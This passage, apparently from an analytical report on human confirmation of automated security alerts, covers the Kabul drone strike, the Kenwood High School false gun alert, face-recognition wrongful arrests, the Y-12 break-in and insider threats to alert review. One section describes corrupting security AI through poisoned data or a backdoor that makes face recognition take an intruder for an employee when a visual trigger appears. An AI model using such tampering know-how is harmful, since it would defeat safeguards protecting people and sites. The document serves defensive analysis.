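A correct confirmation can become useless if the vehicle is then lost. Stibinger and colleagues simulated drones following a source that moved at walking pace. Each run lasted up to three minutes and ended early if the drones received no usable gamma ray for more than 20 seconds. On average, a single drone kept track of the source for 45 seconds, and three drones did so for 133 seconds.

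A van travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds. After one minute, it could be anywhere within about two square kilometres, and after five minutes within about 55, though roads limit where it can go. The search area grows with the square of the time, so a reviewer who takes five minutes instead of one may leave searchers 25 times as much ground to cover. The drones' short flight times are another reason to decide quickly.

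When the drone finds what looks like the same van again, the reviewer has to answer the third question again. White vans are common, and another one may have taken its place during the gap in tracking. Another pass with the radiation detector can show whether the van is still emitting radiation from the same isotope, which ordinary video can't.

Even an unbroken track may not single out one vehicle. In simulations with three drones, the median error was 6.7 metres, which the researchers considered accurate enough to pinpoint a specific vehicle. That is reasonable on an open road, but cars in a queue of traffic are roughly that far apart, and half of the errors were larger.

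### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed such a car for about eight hours. When it pulled into a courtyard, American forces fired a missile.

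The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He had spent the day giving colleagues lifts, running errands and loading containers of water. The analysts interpreted what they saw as preparations for a bombing.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 reported finding no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. The people conducting the strike didn't notice the child, and Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

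No AI alert is known to have started the error. The case is evidence about how people confirm a suspicion, wherever it comes from.

Bayes' theorem shows why eight hours of watching didn't protect Ahmadi. Suppose the odds that a particular white Corolla is carrying a bomb start at 1 to 100. Loading containers into a car is about as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, so seeing it should leave the odds unchanged. If analysts instead treat each such observation as twice as likely for a bomber, they become more certain the longer they watch an innocent driver. Ten observations multiply the odds by 1,024, leaving the analysts about 91% sure that the car is carrying a bomb.

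Said's recommendations were measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. He suggested that strike teams include people whose job is to question the team's conclusions. If a team were tracking a van that may contain nuclear material, such a person could ask whether an ordinary delivery driver would have made the same stops.

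The team following the van could also decide in advance which radiation reading would count against their suspicion. If they expect a strong signal at 10 metres but measure only background radiation on a close pass, the van is probably the wrong one. Without that decision, they could attribute every weak reading to shielding and keep following an innocent driver.

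## Investigated failures of confirmation

The analysts in Kabul misread what they saw, but a confirmation step can also fail after a reviewer has judged an alert correctly. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false alert about a gun. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later to look for a gun.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had a bag of crisps with him. Schools in his county use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's monitoring staff review alerts first and forward the ones they accept to school safety staff, who decide whether to involve the police.

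Most of the times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit that Allen and his friends filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Had accepted the alert and forwarded it |
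| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative | Saw no threat and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal | Reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police | Dispatched officers |
| 7:23 pm | First officer | Arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. According to the lawsuit, many officers had their guns drawn and ordered all four teenagers to their knees. The officers found no gun.

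Omnilert's monitoring staff wrongly confirmed an alert, and the safety officials corrected the error within two minutes. Their decision did not carry through to the response, because cancelling the alert sent a second message but left the first on people's phones. Anyone who opened the first message could still pass it on as a live threat.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and published its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already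 cleared the school grounds. The office concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation.

The principal had no formal part in the decision, since the school system sends principals alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed. But the inspector general found weaknesses in the procedures that let staff report a cancelled alert to the police as a possible active threat, and nobody between the principal and the responding officers checked whether the alert was still active. The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on that claim.

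The principal's doubt also seems to have been lost as the message was passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

### Fifteen people who could start a response

The written rule gave the decision to the safety staff, but in practice any of the 15 recipients could start an armed response by passing on the alert. As with a rule that lets either of two reviewers accept an alert, each added person makes a mistaken response more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, independently of the others. At least one would then call the police after 26% of cancelled alerts, compared with 6% if there were three recipients. The real chance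 per recipient must be far smaller than 2%, but cutting the recipients from 15 to three would still remove about four fifths of the risk.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff open alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The office also recommended training school executives and the police twice a year. It couldn't verify a claim that principals had received in-person training before the alert system started, because the school system supplied no attendance logs.

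The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners that November. It also told administrators to speak directly to senior safety or school officials if they had concerns about an alert. This instruction is useful because safety staff could cancel a true alert, and a principal who recognised a real gun would need a way to object. The principal can call the people who cancelled the alert without causing armed officers to be sent on the principal's opinion alone.

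Training is the weakest of these measures because it relies on someone remembering a rule while they believe a student has a gun. It would be more dependable to replace the original image with a cancellation notice as soon as staff cancel the alert, and to have police dispatchers check the alert's status before sending anyone. However, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. The software also could not replace a screenshot sent by phone, and the lawsuit says the principal sent one. The dispatcher's check would therefore matter more than the notice.

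The route that produced the armed response was also too slow to be a useful backup against a real attack. If Allen had been holding a gun, the police would have arrived 19 minutes after the alert.

### What the alert totals mean

The school system has sent staff thousands of Omnilert alerts since it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These alerts had already passed one review. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required a call to the police.

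The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false. The inspector general's figure doesn't quite support that, because an alert can be reasonable without requiring the police, and some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The share that were false depends on whether alerts for replicas count as false. In this report's terms, these would usually be nuisance alarms, because the software had detected a gun-like object that posed no threat.

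According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Taken literally, that means nine in ten such alerts should be real, yet fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police. Either alerts with high scores were very unusual, or the number wasn't a probability in the ordinary sense. An operator could check by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group showed a real firearm. Without that count, it would be safer not to show the number to a principal.

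The inspector general found no racial bias in the software that flagged Allen, who is black. The alert came from the position and angle of his hand, an object extending slightly beyond the fingers near his hip, and the way the object reflected light, not from the crisp packet alone. The Banner reports that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That is how it is supposed to work, but it doesn't establish that the error rate is the same for everyone. Lighting and contrast with skin could affect how a hand and an object look to a camera. A comparison of false alerts across groups of students would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part and has also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which can't be determined from the software's design.

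Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, who alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol. If this is true, no reviewer could have helped, because there was no alert to review. In its statement on Kenwood, the company explained that it accepts so many false alerts because it considers missing a real gun the worst possible outcome. Setting a low threshold for alerts is defensible, but only if cancelling an alert reliably stops the response.

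### Checks that repeat the machine's answer

At Kenwood, people who looked at the image saw that the alert was wrong. In several American arrests based on face recognition, police compared the same faces themselves and treated their agreement with the software's match as new evidence.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when face-recognition software used by a neighbouring force suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a possible suspect. A Fargo detective compared images of the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded that her face, build and hair matched. Federal marshals arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. She spent 108 days in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota. She left jail on 24 December, after bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

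Based on the dates, Lipps was detained for 163 days, a little over five months, though some accounts put it at nearly six. The bank records and the dismissal of the charges are documented, and Fargo's police chief has acknowledged errors. The claim that nobody from Fargo questioned her before the arrest comes from Lipps herself.

The detective did review the software's match, but relied on the same facial resemblance that had produced it. The bank records could have contradicted both the software and the detective because they didn't depend on appearance, and police could have requested them before the arrest.

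Jason Killinger's arrest shows that independent evidence doesn't help if people reinterpret it to fit the match. In September 2023, face recognition at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched him with a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer a valid driving licence and other documents in his own name. According to his lawsuit, the officer decided that he must be using two identities and arrested him. He spent roughly half a day in custody, and fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed who he was. Killinger also alleges that the officer knowingly left out evidence in his favour.

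A genuine licence should have counted strongly against the match. The officer instead took it for a clever forgery and treated it as evidence for the match, much as the analysts in Kabul did with containers of water. Checking with the issuing authority would have shown whether the licence was genuine.

### How a line-up inherits the error

Police often try to corroborate a face match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph alongside several photographs of other people. This is normally useful because the other photographs, called fillers, show people who fit the witness's description, so an innocent suspect should stand out no more than they do.

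That assumption fails when face recognition is used to find the suspect. Officers choose fillers who fit a short description, such as a man in his thirties with a beard, but the software may have selected the suspect from millions of photographs because his face resembles the culprit's in detail. An innocent suspect is therefore probably the closest lookalike in the line-up, and a careful witness with a good memory may be especially likely to pick him.

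A hypothetical example shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 8% of the time. If the police initially thought the suspect was 50% likely to be guilty, being picked would raise that probability to 88%. Now suppose the software found the suspect, and the witness would pick an innocent lookalike of this kind 40% of the time. Being picked would then raise the probability to only 60%.

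A common safeguard is to have the line-up run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. This prevents hints, but it doesn't address the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. Adding more fillers doesn't help much unless they resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. Police could use the software's other close matches as fillers, which would make the test fairer but would also make it harder for a witness to identify a guilty suspect.

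Sometimes the witness isn't independent even before the line-up begins. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a security contractor picked him from six photographs. The contractor had seen only the store's video, not the theft itself, so the line-up was just another person comparing a photograph with the footage.

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in 2024. Under the settlement, detectives need independent evidence connecting a person with the crime before they may put someone found by face recognition in a line-up. If they first find evidence that the suspect's phone was near the shop, for example, the line-up tests a suspicion based on more than appearance.

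In January 2025, the Washington Post counted eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Lipps, Killinger and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case against a Kentucky detective is unresolved, bring the total to 11. This is a minimum because many police forces don't record how often they use the technology, and defendants who never learn that software suggested their name can't complain about it. An innocent person may also plead guilty to get out of jail, which makes the match look correct. Nobody can calculate how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because the total numbers of searches and resulting arrests are unknown.

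### Real alarms at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached and defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear weapons. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Its sensors triggered several alarms, but nobody properly assessed them.

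The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes several missed chances to recognise the intrusion. Guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off near the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside checked the area with a movable camera. It showed two of the protesters, already through the outer fence and cutting the next one, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the nearby gun port or window.

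The protesters then beat on the wall with a hammer. Officers who heard it assumed, without checking, that maintenance workers had arrived, because workers sometimes appeared at night without warning. Site officials told the inspectors that such work required approval through an established process that included the guards' employer. The inspectors couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

Even the officer who finally drove to the building didn't notice the protesters until they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually took control.

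The fixed camera covering the place where the protesters entered had been out of service for about six months, which made the assessment harder. Policy required guards to assess alarms with fixed cameras, partly because an intruder can watch a movable one and enter when it points elsewhere. But several officers believed that movable cameras were acceptable, and some learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

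The camera repair at Y-12 was slow because the site classed cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical". The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. Y-12 staff who tested security equipment checked only that it was sending a feed, not that all its features worked. One feature of a device near the building had failed, and nobody could say when. The inspectors thought guards would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone if the feature had been working.

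The usual substitute for a broken camera was to send an officer to look, which specialists call a compensatory measure. This can work for a few days, but at Y-12 it became a reason not to repair the equipment. Federal officials said they could not force the contractor to make repairs as long as a substitute was in place. On the night of the break-in, the substitute failed too, because nobody went promptly to look.

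False alarms probably contributed, although the evidence is weaker than for the broken equipment. A senior official at the agency responsible for the site said that false alarms, together with the overuse of compensatory measures, may have made the guards complacent. The inspectors didn't publish the number of false alarms or compare the guards' responses before and after that number rose. They described an officer silencing an alarm without looking, which could have resulted from such complacency, but also from poor training or one person's carelessness.

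### Good ratings before the break-in

An assessment in May 2012 had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspectors didn't dispute this but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. By the IAEA's formula, a site whose sensors respond to 95% of intruders, but whose guards recognise only 20% of those alarms, detects 19% of intruders.

Managers also received favourable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. The contractors and federal officials both received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed. One company maintained the cameras and sensors while another employed the guards, so the people who had to assess alarms did not control the repairs.

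The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General made eight recommendations, which included verifying that all critical equipment worked, setting clearer priorities for repairs, checking the information that contractors supplied, and regularly reviewing their performance in depth. The site reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and added features to reduce false alarms. The agency also placed the guards under the contractor that ran the site. These measures address the conditions in which guards work as well as the officers on duty that night. They still need checking, since one of the repaired cameras failed again within days.

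Testing the guards was also difficult. A planted alarm measures how well guards assess alarms only if they don't know it is coming. On 29 August 2012, a federal inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a patrol vehicle the night before guards were due to take it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that officials suspended testing and rewrote the questions. Eight years earlier, the same office had found that two Y-12 guards saw computer simulations of the scenarios in a performance test before taking it.

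At a 2013 U.S. congressional hearing, one legislator said that reviews had been finding the same problem in the department's nuclear security for more than a decade. An investigator's recommendation therefore needs to be tested, because a site that accepts one hasn't yet shown that its guards will respond better.

### An alarm that deserved dismissal

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to confirm a missile warning is the best-known case of a person correctly overruling a machine in a high-consequence setting. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellite had detected as the heat of rocket engines.

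In later interviews, Petrov gave his reasons for reporting the alert as a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since a small attack would invite retaliation without preventing it. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite's images hadn't seen the missiles, and ground radar hadn't detected any, although radar couldn't have confirmed a launch until the missiles rose above the horizon several minutes later.

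These reasons differ in strength. The operators' images were only a partial check because they came from the same satellite system. Radar would have been an independent check, but it was too late to help with Petrov's first report. The argument from the number of missiles relied on an assumption about how an enemy would behave. That assumption could have been wrong, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned this way could have exploited it. Petrov said that he had been far from certain.

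Like Petrov, the officer who silenced the alarm at Y-12 treated a warning as harmless. Petrov had reasons specific to that warning and looked for contrary evidence, while the Y-12 officer didn't look out of the window. It would be a mistake to judge the two only by their results, because a guard who dismisses alarms without checking will be right nearly every time if nearly all of them are false.

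How close the world came to war that night is disputed. Popular accounts often credit Petrov alone with preventing a nuclear war. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. But relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very tense, leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and a confident report of an attack could have influenced them. Much of the public account also rests on what Petrov and a retired commander said years later.

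### What cases can and can't establish

Reconstructing a failure can show how several safeguards fail together, which can't be seen from each safeguard's error rate alone. Suppose a site has five safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 100,000 intrusions. Now suppose that on 1% of nights a shared weakness, such as a tired shift with broken cameras, makes each one fail half the time. All five then fail about once in 3,100 intrusions, more than 30 times as often, although each safeguard's average failure rate barely changes.

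The safeguards at Y-12 shared weaknesses. The guards used the wrong camera because the right one was broken, and the habit of relying on guards to make up for broken equipment may have made them less alert when an alarm sounded. At Kenwood, the officers at the scene couldn't independently check the principal's account because their information came from the principal's call. An investigator can find these connections by asking why each person acted as they did, but not by counting alarms and outcomes.

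Investigated cases can't show how often confirmation fails, because investigations usually begin after someone is harmed. If Allen and his friends had gone home before 7:23 pm, the same mistake would probably have ended with a short patrol and no report. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) describes another alert in the same county, in which the police responded and found no threat. Events like that rarely lead to an official inquiry, and successful confirmations are even less likely to. Two known police responses to false alerts in one school system therefore can't be used to estimate a reliable error rate or to compare the system fairly with schools that don't use the software.

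Hindsight also makes the correct decision look more obvious than it was. Someone who knows that the object was a crisp packet will see a crisp packet in the picture. Investigators could test how difficult the decision was by mixing the image with pictures of real guns and harmless objects and showing the whole set to reviewers who don't know the case.

The missing rates would have to come from routine records. A school system could log every cancelled alert that someone later reports to the police, whether or not officers confront anyone. A nuclear site could record every alarm that a guard silences without looking at video or sending an officer. Both events are much more common than a wrongful detention or a break-in, so a manager could count them and correct the procedure before anyone is harmed.

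## Insiders who confirm, dismiss or alter alerts

The guards at Y-12 and the principal at Kenwood meant no harm. An insider could cause the same outcomes on purpose, and the records might look identical. The reviewer's post is attractive to such a person because a single decision can stop the response to a real intruder or start one against an innocent person.

A corrupt decision can also pass for an honest mistake. Suppose 1% of reviewers are corrupt and would always dismiss an alert for an accomplice, while honest reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of true alerts, as in the camera example. When an investigator finds that a reviewer dismissed a true alert, the chance that the reviewer is corrupt rises from 1% to only about 9%, so the reviewer is still probably honest.

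Test alerts don't solve this problem. They measure skill, and a corrupt reviewer can judge every alert carefully except the one that matters.

### Four ways to corrupt an alert

Eggers and Sample warn that a person in the loop may compromise a system through malice as well as by mistake. They add that if somebody corrupted the AI itself, it might raise no alert, or so many that guards overlook the real intrusion. It might also fail to recognise an adversary or mistake a colleague for one. A system for tracking stolen material might lose track of it or send responders to the wrong place.

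They attribute these consequences to attacks on the AI's data or model. Such an attack can enter by five routes: insiders, wired networks, wireless connections, portable media such as USB drives, and suppliers. But even a reviewer who can't alter the software can cause some of the same harm by giving the wrong answer.

| What happens | Possible result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer dismisses a true alert | Nobody responds to a real intruder | A poor image, or habit after many false alerts |
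| A reviewer confirms a false alert | Guards go to the wrong place or confront an innocent person | A close lookalike |
| Someone changes the watchlist, threshold or training data | No alert, too many alerts or the wrong name | Routine maintenance or poor data |
| An outsider deceives or threatens an honest reviewer | Either of the two wrong decisions | The reviewer believed a plausible story |

Changing the system can do more damage than corrupting a reviewer because it affects every shift. If someone removes a face from the watchlist, even an honest reviewer will never see an alert for it. Eggers and Sample also describe tampering that leaves face recognition working normally but makes it mistake an intruder for an employee when a particular visual feature appears. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this because the test pictures are unlikely to include the feature. In 2020,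 they considered attacks on AI much less likely than simpler cyber or physical attacks, but expected attacks on AI to become more frequent over the following three to ten years.

A false confirmation may be harder to expose with the drone than with the camera. If a specialist deliberately sent the police after the wrong van, few people at a command post could tell from the gamma-ray spectrum.

### What insiders have done

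Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, bulk material disappeared unnoticed, which they take as a sign that insiders were responsible there too. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in Podolsk in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

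Insiders have also damaged nuclear plants. One set off explosives on the pressure vessel of South Africa's Koeberg reactor in 1982, before it began operating. In 2012, someone apparently put coolant into the oil system of an emergency generator at San Onofre in California. In a study of American reactors and construction sites, the NRC counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 sites between 1974 and 1980 and attributed most of the acts to insiders.

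In Bunn and Sagan's account, none of these thefts or acts of sabotage depended on an automated alert. These cases show that people with access steal and sabotage, but not how often they do so by misusing an alarm screen.

The evidence about guards comes from outside the nuclear industry. One database attributes 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to the guards, so a site can't assume that the people who assess its alarms are trustworthy. The figure doesn't necessarily mean that guards are more likely to steal than their colleagues, because it also depends on how many of the people with access were guards.

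Investigators may fail to identify an insider even when the sabotage is obvious. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) collects the views of 15 specialists at American national laboratories. Some cited the unsolved 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel-4 reactor as an example of the limits of badge records and security cameras. A badge record can list everyone who entered an area but can't show which of them did the damage.

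### Two reviewers and a corrupt one

A two-person rule protects against one kind of corrupt decision and makes the other easier. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, and honest reviewers make no mistakes. If both must confirm an alert, either one can block it. The chance that at least one is corrupt is:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

If either may confirm, insiders can block a true alert only when both reviewers are corrupt:

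0.01² = 0.01%

The risks are reversed when an insider wants guards to act on a false alert. This takes two corrupt reviewers if both must confirm the alert, but only one if either may confirm it.

| Rule | Chance that insiders can block a true alert | Chance that insiders can confirm a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two reviewers, either may confirm | 0.01% | 1.99% |
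| Three reviewers, any two decide | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Some rules, such as Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, require two people to confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. This makes it easier for a corrupt reviewer to let an accomplice into a power plant, because either reviewer can block action by refusing to confirm the alert.

Letting any two of three reviewers decide reduces both risks, but it is expensive because keeping one more person at a screen all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees.

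All these percentages are too optimistic if the insider can choose when to act. An intruder with an accomplice among the reviewers would come during the accomplice's shift, when a both-must-confirm rule offers no protection. An insider who wants to cause a false response can wait for an honest partner to make a mistake. With ten false alerts a day and a partner who accepts 5% of them, the partner would make one about every other day. The 0.01% in the table applies only when the insider needs a particular false alert confirmed.

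Corruption may not be independent either. If a gang that recruits one reviewer has a 10% chance of recruiting the other, both will be corrupt 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as in the table.

A gang can also coerce both people. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as police officers, kidnapped their families and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check can prevent people from acting to protect their families.

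*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that cause one another from failures with a common external cause. If one reviewer bribes or misleads the other, the first failure causes the second. At the Northern Bank, the gang was a common external cause. The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Seating reviewers apart and hiding their answers from each other makes it harder for one to influence the other, but it wouldn't stop a gang that threatened both families. A silent signal for reporting threats might stop such a gang, if the reviewers dared to use it.

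Williams, Abbott and Charlton (2020) argue in *Phase I Closeout Report* that a two-person rule counters insiders only if employees carry it out as part of their normal work. If one reviewer lends the other a password, for example, a single person can give both answers.

### Whether more guards make a site safer

A larger team is more likely to include an insider. If each member has a 1% chance of being corrupt, a team of ten has a 9.6% chance of including at least one corrupt person, and a team of 50 has nearly a 40% chance.

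Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He identified three ways this could happen. In a common-mode error, a single fault, such as an insider, defeats several protections at once. In social shirking, each person takes less care because others are on duty. In overcompensation, people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

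Bunn and Sagan cite the 1984 assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, as an example of guards becoming the threat. After death threats against her that year, officials assigned extra security staff to her residence. Two of her bodyguards, one long-serving and one newly added, then conspired to kill her. The officer in charge of her security said the changes were meant to prevent an attack from outside.

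Sagan used a simple model to illustrate shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on that assumption. In his alternatives, each additional guard reduces everyone's remaining effectiveness by 15% or 5%, so it never reaches zero. If e is the effectiveness of each of n guards and one success is enough, then:

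effectiveness of the whole force = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per added guard | Each loses 15% of what remains | Each loses 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the gradual decline more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, which would make little sense if guards became useless once there were six of them. But he notes that there are no public data on how strongly guards affect one another. He suggests collecting them from mock attacks designed by people independent of the guard force, although guards who know they are in a test may shirk less.

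Bunn accepts that more guards mean more potential insiders. He adds that hurried hiring can weaken background checks and overtime can tire guards, and he cites some evidence that both happened at American plants after 2001. But he argues that a larger force can also limit the damage one insider does. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the other four are in serious trouble, but one turncoat among 20 should make little difference. A site also needs enough people to operate a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

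In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the larger force less secure, and shirking worsened this effect, but overcompensation did not cause it. Because the simulation is based on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that his argument is consistent, but not that real guards behave this way.

Bunn's reply about numbers works less well for reviewers than for armed guards. Nineteen loyal guards can outfight one turncoat, but if only one reviewer sees an alert, that reviewer can dismiss it no matter how many colleagues are in the building. Adding reviewers helps only if the procedure also sends them the alert.

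Requiring a second reviewer to confirm alerts reduces the number of false alerts accepted unless shirking is severe. If a single reviewer accepts 5% of false alerts, two independent reviewers who must both confirm would each have to accept about 22% before the pair accepted as many.

### Limiting what one insider can do

Someone who can both review alerts and edit the watchlist could stop an accomplice's alert from appearing. Separating these duties prevents this, especially if a second person must approve every change to the list, threshold or model. The site also needs to check for unapproved changes. Sending a known test face past the camera can reveal that someone has raised the threshold, but not that someone has deleted a different face from the list. To detect a deletion, the site would have to compare the list with a copy that the system's administrators can't alter.

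Separating the power to change a system from the job of reviewing its alerts can cause problems, as it did at Y-12, where one company maintained the cameras and another employed the guards who needed them. A site can keep these roles separate and still give reviewers a quick way to report faults and demand repairs. It will also need other measures against reviewers who dismiss true alerts.

Random assignment makes it harder for an intruder to rely on an accomplice. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty, one of them is the accomplice, and the software sends each alert to two of them at random. If both must confirm an alert, the accomplice's chance of receiving and blocking the intruder's alert falls from near certainty to 20%. If one confirmation is enough, an honest reviewer will always see the alert and can confirm it. The software has to choose the reviewers after the alert appears, and reviewers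 must not be able to swap cases.

Random assignment changes nothing when only two reviewers are on duty. Several sites could share reviewers, but reviewers at other sites would know less about local staff and routines. The connection between the sites would also give attackers another target.

Good records help distinguish corruption from error. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, recommend keeping audit logs for systems that verify identities and requiring a written reason whenever a person departs from the system's recommendation. For a dismissed alert, an investigator would also need the images, the score, the threshold and the version of the watchlist in use. Without the images, for example, the investigator could not check a reviewer's claim that the picture had been too dark.

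Reviewers and their managers should not be able to edit these records. Eggers and Sample cite American guidance acknowledging that attackers may target the software that collects security logs and change or delete its data. Sending a copy of each event to a separate organisation as it occurs would make this harder. Even an unaltered log shows only which account dismissed an alert, so an insider who used a colleague's account could direct suspicion at that colleague.

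Checking a sample of dismissed alerts can expose an insider, but the check may come too late to stop the accomplice. If an auditor checks a random 5% of dismissals, the chance of examining the one that let an intruder in is only 5%. Sampling works better against repeated theft. If an insider has to dismiss 20 alerts while an accomplice removes material in small amounts, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a 20% sample has a 99% chance.

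The site in the camera example dismisses fewer than ten alerts a day, so it doesn't need to sample its dismissals. A second person could check every one within minutes and send any doubtful one to a supervisor. This would have much the same effect as letting either reviewer escalate an alert, and would also catch honest mistakes.

Whoever runs the audit should choose the cases after the shift, without the reviewers' involvement. The auditor should also see some confirmed alerts and planted threats without knowing which are which. An auditor who knew that colleagues had dismissed every case would expect to agree with them.

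### Software that looks for insiders

AI can also watch staff for unusual behaviour. Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas tested this at the university's small research reactor. Williams and colleagues installed commercial software whose neural network learned when people normally went through each door, so it could report departures from that pattern. In the first three months, the software collected 13,653 records from door readers and 694 from intrusion sensors.

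At a university laboratory, people's movements were more regular than the researchers had expected. The same two people's credentials nearly always opened the building on working days, and individual students kept more regular hours than students as a group. The software could also learn how long a person took to walk between two doors, which for one person was expected to be 42 to 66 seconds.

The researchers then staged insider scenarios. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports results from four periods of data collection, the last of which used a different software tool.

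| Staged behaviour | Tool 1, 2019–20 | Tool 1, 2020 | Tool 1, 2020–22 | Tool 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a restricted door without permission | Detected in all cases | All | All | All |
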